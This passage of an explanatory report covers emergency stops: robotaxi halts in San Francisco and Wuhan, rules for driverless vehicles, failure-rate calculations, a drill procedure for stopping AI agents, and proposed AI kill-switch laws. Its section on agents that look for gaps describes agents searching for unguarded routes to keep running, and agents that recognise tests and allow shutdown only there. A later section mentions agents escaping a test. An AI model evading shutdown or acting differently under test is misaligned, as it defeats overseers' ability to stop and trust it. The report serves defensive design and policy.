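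These figures don't measure how much the cars blocked traffic. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that some of the cars it retrieved were parked out of the way. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the outage and the dark traffic lights. That is plausible, and its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But it doesn't excuse a design in which the same blackout increased both the traffic and the number of questions.

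Waymo ended the problem by telling the whole fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to its depots in groups, according to Smart Cities Dive. This was a better fleet-wide command than an immediate stop. But Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. Software that treats each car separately can't easily work out that order.

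Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. These changes should help in another blackout. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, was more worried about an earthquake, which could damage roads and the mobile network as well as the power supply.

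### Baidu in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, without an outside emergency. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding and reported no injuries. Carscoops reported around 200 affected cars and several collisions.

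Passengers had different experiences with the car's emergency controls. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one who reached customer service within seconds of pressing the SOS button, opened the door and walked away. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes another, a man called Lu, whose car stopped on an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. He told Chinese media that the SOS button didn't connect and that the system kept cutting off his calls from the screen. Opening the door would have been little help to him because he had nowhere safe to walk.

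After nearly two hours, Lu's car drove itself to the shoulder, so its motor, steering and brakes were working by then. They may have been working all along, in which case the car could have pulled over at the start.

The police account doesn't explain what the system failure was, and two explanations have circulated:

- **A command from staff.** Baidu engineers ordered cars to stop where they were to collect data, without authorisation. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes this to reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters on the preliminary investigation. Carscoops attributes it to an unnamed source.
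- **A lost connection.** The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a stop in lane as their minimal risk condition. This appears in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days after the halt, which gives no source for it.

The reports of a staff command are somewhat better sourced, but neither explanation is confirmed. According to NOWnews, investigators expected to finish their report by the end of May. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

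If staff did send the command, the remote stop itself was the hazard. One order reached cars across much of the city, and apparently nothing checked where they were before they stopped. Requiring a second person to approve any order to more than a few cars would help prevent this, but it could also delay a stop in an emergency, such as a hack of the fleet. A reasonable compromise is to let one person order the fleet to pull over, but require a second person's approval to stop many cars in their lanes.

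If the cars lost their connection, a fail-safe rule worked as intended and still created a dangerous situation. Loss of signal should stop a factory machine immediately, but on a road it should start a manoeuvre that the car can finish without the network. China's draft mandatory standard for automated driving takes this approach, requiring the vehicle to control itself reasonably when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技.

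China stopped issuing permits for new robotaxis after the halt, NOWnews reports, citing Bloomberg. Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in early August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). That month, Apollo Go updated its app's risk warning to list network failures, power failures and hacking among the known risks, which passengers accept when they order a ride.

### The UN rules of June 2026

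In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human, and monitor its performance after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The vehicle must also record safety data, which should help investigators find out why it stopped.

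The central requirement for stopping is that the vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition when it can't continue safely. The rules set out when it must do this, but not how or where it should end up. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises proposed guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under this guidance, the vehicle should come to a complete stop with its parking brake on, and it may switch on its hazard lights. It can stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

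This flexibility is reasonable because a vehicle with failed steering can't reach a parking space. But it makes the requirement easy to meet on paper. An inspector would have to ask the manufacturer which faults lead to a stop in lane, and why the vehicle couldn't stop somewhere safer.

The reporting rules may have a larger gap. Manufacturers have to report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering body SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft didn't require a report when the vehicle reached one but stopped in an unsafe place, or when the manoeuvre caused conflicts with other traffic. Under that wording, a car that stopped in the fast lane of an elevated road could count as a success. GlobalAutoRegs also records that officials amended the fallback requirements again before the vote, so the final wording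 needs checking on this point.

### The American letter on first responders

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency said these were not rare cases that developers could leave until later.

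Some of these vehicles failed to stop, and others stopped in the wrong place. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* reports that a robotaxi froze in front of an ambulance after a fatal shooting at a bar in Austin, Texas, and a police officer had to get in and drive it away. A stationary car may have reached what its software defines as a minimal risk condition even as the risk to the people waiting for the ambulance increased.

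The officer could drive the robotaxi away because it had a steering wheel and pedals and allowed the officer to take control. Some newer robotaxis have neither, so officers will need another way to move them, such as a low-speed control that works without the mobile network. That control would also attract thieves, so the manufacturer would have to restrict access in a way that doesn't make officers search for a password.

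In its letter to autonomous vehicle companies about interference with first responders, NHTSA promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their proposals, and threatened enforcement against companies that didn't address serious problems. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* presented that date as the deadline for a solution rather than for scheduling the meetings. NHTSA set no limit on how long a vehicle may block an ambulance, and no test that a vehicle must pass.

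NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, lists related work on national performance standards for automated vehicles, new safety guidance and an update to the federal braking standard. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, the agency later asked for comments on interim guidance about exemptions for commercial driverless vehicles. Exemptions determine which vehicles may go into service, so they could include conditions about first responders. The performance standards are more likely to produce a measurable requirement, but they are still at an early stage.

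### Data on brakes and on remote stops

Engineers have for decades measured braking under fixed speeds, loads and road surfaces, so a buyer can compare two cars or check whether one car's braking has got worse. No similar measurements are publicly available for remote stops. A buyer would need to know how often a stop command reaches the car, how long the car takes to respond, and where it stops.

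The Waymo filing contains some of the best public figures, but they cover only one company and one day. When the regulator asked how long the stops lasted before anyone corrected them, Waymo gave the number of stops and the proportion that ended with the car driving on, but not the duration. It had at first claimed that the number of stops was also confidential. The figures also describe cars waiting for permission to move, so they are little help in judging whether an order to stop would have reached them.

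Comparing companies is even harder. Senator Edward Markey investigated remote assistance at several of them and told NHTSA that their policies and staff qualification requirements vary widely (Markey, 2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, wants federal rules for remote operations, including a requirement for a backup in case of catastrophic failure.

A city that licenses robotaxis could require the company to run a drill on a quiet night. The company would order every car in one district to pull over, first with the network working normally and then with part of it switched off. Observers would record how long the slowest cars took, how many stopped in a traffic lane, and how many never received the order. The average time would be misleading, because a fleet in which 95 cars park within a minute and five stay on a bridge for two hours averages about seven minutes.

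## Calculating and testing whether a stop will work

A successful drill shows only that the stop worked on that occasion. To judge how reliable it will be over years, engineers estimate its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it won't work when needed. If that chance is 0.01 and a chemical plant needs the stop twice a year, the stop will fail about once in 50 years. A company with 1,000 such plants should expect 20 failures a year.

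### Safety levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems built from electronic parts, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has five performance levels (PLs), from "a" to "e". The UR10e's rating, PLd, is the second highest.

| IEC 61508 level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Nearest ISO 13849 level |
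|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b or c |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

The per-demand figures apply to stops needed no more than once a year. If workers open a robot's cage 50 times a day, a broken interlock will leave someone unprotected within the hour, so the hourly failure rate is more useful. ISO 13849 uses only that rate. At the weaker end of PLd, 1,000 robot arms running day and night would have about nine dangerous failures a year in total.

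To reach a level under either standard, a stop must have a low enough calculated failure rate and also meet rules about the circuit's structure and how programmers write and check the software. The standards include these rules because nobody can reliably calculate a failure rate for programming mistakes.

### One channel and two

The dangerous faults are the hidden ones, such as a welded contact or a monitor that has crashed without anyone noticing. Let *L* be the rate at which these faults appear and *T* the time between tests that would reveal them. The chance that one appears between two tests is about *LT*. It appears at a random moment, so on average the stop is then broken for half the interval. The probability of failure on demand is therefore about

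*LT* / 2

With one hidden fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability that the stop fails on demand is 0.0044, or about one failure in 228 demands, which is within the SIL 2 range.

Suppose either of two channels, meaning separate sets of parts, can stop the system. The stop fails only if both have broken. At time *t* after the last test, each channel has broken with probability *Lt*, so both have broken with probability (*Lt*)². The average over the test interval *T* is (*LT*)²/3, or 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for one channel.

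This assumes that the channels break independently. If a share *b* of the faults are common-cause failures that disable both channels, the probability becomes

((1 − *b*)*LT*)² / 3 + *bLT* / 2

| Share of common faults (*b*) | Probability of failure on demand | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000026 | 171 times |
| 0.05 | 0.00024 | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.0044 | none |

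Even when only one fault in 20 affects both channels, those faults cause about 90% of the failures, so a third channel with the same weakness would barely help.

Two software stops on one computer, such as a program that tells agents to exit and another that ends them by force, probably belong near the bottom of the table. They share an operating system, a clock, a disk, a network connection and perhaps an administrator's password. If half of the dangerous faults affect both, the second program only halves the chance of failure. Moving it to a separate machine with its own power and credentials would help far more. IEC 61508 has a scoring method for estimating *b*, which usually gives between 0.5% and 10%, but it is for physical equipment with some separation, so designers shouldn't use those figures for two programs on one server.

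Writing the second program separately helps less than one might expect. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The individual versions were quite reliable, but they failed on the same cases much more often than they would by chance, as people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard.

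A second channel also roughly doubles the number of nuisance trips, since either channel can stop the system by mistake. Many chemical plants therefore use three channels and stop when any two agree. With *b* at 0.05, this arrangement fails on about 0.00029 of demands, slightly more often than two channels do, but one faulty sensor can no longer halt the plant on its own.

### Testing more often, and testing everything

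Frequent testing often costs less than adding a second channel. Testing the single channel every week instead of every year cuts its probability of failure from 0.0044 to 0.000084, which is lower than that of two channels tested yearly with *b* at 0.05. An agent platform can run such a test automatically every night.

This calculation counts only faults that the test can find. Suppose the weekly test misses one fault in ten, perhaps because it checks that the stop order arrives but not that the agent loses its credentials. The missed faults build up for as long as the system is in use. Over ten years they add an average of 0.0044 to the probability that the stop fails, so the weekly test does no better than a complete test once a year. Knight Capital's broken order counter was a fault of this kind, because no test ever exercised it.

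The calculation also has to cover the whole stop chain. When the links' failure probabilities are small, a designer can add them together. Analysts of chemical plants commonly assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. At that rate, a stop that needs a person to decide has an overall failure probability of about 0.1, even when the equipment after that person is SIL 3. A company's on-call engineers may fail more or less often than that, but OpenAI's two and a half hours in September suggest that every calculation should include human failure.

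### How many tests a claim needs

A vendor might claim that its stop works 999 times in 1,000. If the real reliability is *R*, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is *R* to the power *n*. To support a claim at 95% confidence, the buyer needs enough tests that a stop falling short of the claim would pass them all at most one time in 20. That means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *R*

| Reliability claimed | Tests needed without a failure |
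|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

A company that runs one successful drill a month for a year can claim only about 78% reliability. To claim 99.9% reliability with one failed test, it needs about 4,740 tests in all. It should choose the number of tests in advance instead of testing until the results look good. If it repairs the fault, it must start the count again because the repaired system is a new system.

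The same is true of software updates. A company that changes its agent platform every week would need to run about 18 tests an hour to support a claim of 0.999 for each version. That rate is feasible for automatic tests in a copy of the system, but not for tests that need an engineer to respond. The tests must also resemble the emergencies, because 2,995 successful stops of an idle agent don't show whether the stop would work on an agent in the middle of a task.

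### Rockets and the Starship delay

A rocket's kill switch is especially hard to test, because a full test destroys the rocket. The switch, called a flight termination system, usually sets off explosive charges that cut open the fuel tanks, so that a rocket that has gone off course breaks up before it can reach a populated area. When a failure could cause enough casualties, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. The parts on the rocket and any parts on the ground must each meet this requirement.

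Engineers can't destroy 2,995 rockets in tests, so they assess the system's reliability from its parts. They duplicate the electronics and test components under more heat and vibration than a flight should produce. They can also fire a sample of detonators at different energies, estimate the energy at which 999 in 1,000 would go off, and then supply more than that. The operator of an agent platform could similarly measure how stopping time grows as agents are added, and then run well below the number at which the stop becomes too slow.

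On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas for the first time. Several engines failed and the rocket began to tumble. An onboard computer correctly set off the charges meant to destroy it, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds, according to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. It broke up over the sea, in an area closed to traffic, and nobody was injured. The FAA required 63 corrective actions after the accident, and SpaceX strengthened the termination system and tested it again before the next flight.

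The detection, decision and transmission steps of the stop chain all worked, and the charges fired, but they didn't make a big enough hole. This system would have passed a test that checked only whether the charges fired. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent is to record a successful stop when the platform returns "terminated", without checking whether anything is still running or about to run.

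### Agents that look for the gap

These calculations assume that faults occur at random, but an agent that is trying to keep running can search for weaknesses. A stop may work in 999 of 1,000 ordinary emergencies and fail in the other because of one unguarded route. Once an agent has found that route, the stop is almost certain to fail. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Running more ordinary drills would not settle the question.

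Tests can also be misleading if the agent can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but if an agent allowed shutdown only in tests, 2,995 clean results would not be evidence of how it behaves in real use.

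Three measures partly address these problems. A designer can assume in the calculation that any stop needing the agent's cooperation will fail. Testers with the agent's permissions can try to defeat the stop in an isolated copy of the system. This finds weaknesses but doesn't yield a probability of failure, since another team might look elsewhere. The operator can also test the stop during real work. Netflix has for years used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own working servers at random and check that its service survives. An operator could similarly freeze one real agent session in 1,000 at a random moment, check that everything stopped, and resume it. The agent can't detect such a test beforehand, because the session is the same as any other until the freeze.

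### A test procedure for an agent stop

Before testing, the operator should write down the safe state and the time limit, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. The test can then go like this:

1. **Fill the system.** Run as many agents as on the busiest day, including helper agents and long tool calls, with dummy versions of the bank and other outside services. A stop order that arrives quickly on an empty network may wait behind other traffic on a full one.
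2. **Create the danger.** Make one agent do something that should trigger the stop, and start the clock then. Don't warn the staff on duty. Hold some drills at night, and some when the usual manager is away, to find out whether the people present know that they may order the stop.
3. **Count what is left.** When the time limit expires, list the surviving programs, virtual machines, valid credentials, scheduled tasks and queued actions. Use records the agents can't change, such as the cloud provider's bill and the dummy bank's log.
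4. **Cut the signals.** In separate runs, switch off the monitor, the service that holds the stop orders, and the network between them. Then switch them off together. Each time, check that the agents stop within the planned period.
5. **Try to restart it.** Reboot the machines, restore the services and leave them overnight. No agent should resume until someone has reset the stop and given a separate order to start.
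6. **Repair and repeat.** Rerun the whole test after any repair and after any update to the model, the harness or the platform.

The third step is the one operators most often reduce to a glance at a dashboard. Suppose a drill stops 700 agents in 20 seconds and the dashboard shows none running, but outside records show four helper programs, one valid access token and 31 payments due at midnight. The operator has stopped the agents but has not reached the safe state. Each leftover also suggests a repair, such as linking helpers to the agent that started them or holding the payment queue.

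Between drills, the operator should record what triggered each nuisance trip, how long the stop took, how long the work was down, and whether anyone changed the trigger afterwards. These trips serve as unplanned tests under real conditions, provided someone checks that everything stopped. A rising count is an early warning that staff will be tempted to disable the stop. The operator should also investigate a sudden fall, because it may mean that someone has already disabled it.

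### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This wording is useful because the designer has to define what a safe state is. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

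The Act doesn't specify how quickly a stop must work or how likely it may be to fail, though technical standards could supply figures later. It applies these duties "as appropriate and proportionate". The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An agent that writes code or pays invoices may not count as high-risk, so the duties may not cover it. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the large general-purpose models behind such agents, but this regulatory procedure is much too slow to stop an incident in progress.

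The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific. Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must end the danger as fast as possible without creating new risks. The rules on latching and restarting are much like those in ISO 13850. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, which the failure-rate formulas leave out.

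For machines whose behaviour evolves as they learn, the regulation requires that the control system keep the machine within its defined task and space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Before sale, an outside body must assess any self-evolving component that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. It is debatable whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory, like the one used to detect people near the UR3 arm, so a cautious manufacturer would get the assessment.

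### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law requiring a stop for AI systems. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress. It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year through CISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

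A covered company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the work to an earlier version. This requirement is sensible because hospitals or power companies may depend on the model.

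If the department decides that a serious incident has occurred, it could order the company to take any of the four actions. The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it has complied, which inspectors would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million.

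The bill lists functions for a stop but sets no measure of performance, such as a stopping time or failure probability, and doesn't call for drills. The department could include these in the detailed rules or voluntary standards it would write, but the bill doesn't require it to. Inspections come only after an emergency order, so a faulty switch might not be found until it is needed.

Under another clause, a technical defect isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This rightly protects a company that tests its stop and finds a fault. But the 30 days start only on discovery, so a company can avoid the deadline by never testing. Requiring tests at fixed intervals would close this gap and also put a limit on *T* in the formula.

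The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. One could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Even if the exclusion didn't apply, an unreleased model would probably fall outside the bill because it earns no revenue. Congress could fix this by covering any model above the computing threshold from the start of training.

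Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents a broader objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough to help, and that companies would do only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". The first point is strong when the harm takes minutes, but weaker when an incident lasts for days, as the July breach did. The second is a fair criticism of the bill as written, because a company can have a shutdown command that satisfies the list but has never worked under load. It is weaker against a law with a measured standard, because a legal minimum can be demanding, as the FAA's 0.999 is.

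Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted a vote before the end of the current Congress. If there is no vote by early January, someone has to introduce the bill again. Its chances may then improve, because Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

### Other American bills

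Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. It would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and would let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said that an open-ended rule could reach search engines and software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought a committee would cause delay. Thresholds like those in Lieu's bill would largely address Paul's worry about scope.

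According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". This could apply before release, when the July and September incidents happened. Government-licensed organisations would assess how companies respond to risks, and they would be well placed to witness a stop drill. WLRN also describes the planned Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask NIST for guidance on tracking agents and monitoring their actions. The count in step 3 of the test procedure requires such tracking.

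Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Whether a system can subvert a shutdown depends on both the system and the shutdown mechanism, so a regulator would have to specify the mechanism.

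### California's order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He returned to the idea in an executive order he signed on 18 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

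The order directs state officials to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch is feasible, but it doesn't require anyone to build one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Five days after signing it, Newsom named experts to help. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), has a headline about "advancing creation" of the switch, which goes further than the order does. Any requirement would need a change in state law, and federal legislation could override it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports, though Trahan has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

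Under the order, officials are also to consider making companies report incidents in which they lose control of a system, and placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories. These measures may turn out to be more useful than the switch. Incident reports that record when the alarm sounded, who could order the stop and how long the stop took would give engineers their first real data for estimating failure rates. Auditors could watch unannounced drills and publish the results. The federal bill, by contrast, would exempt nonpublic information in companies' submissions from freedom-of-information requests.
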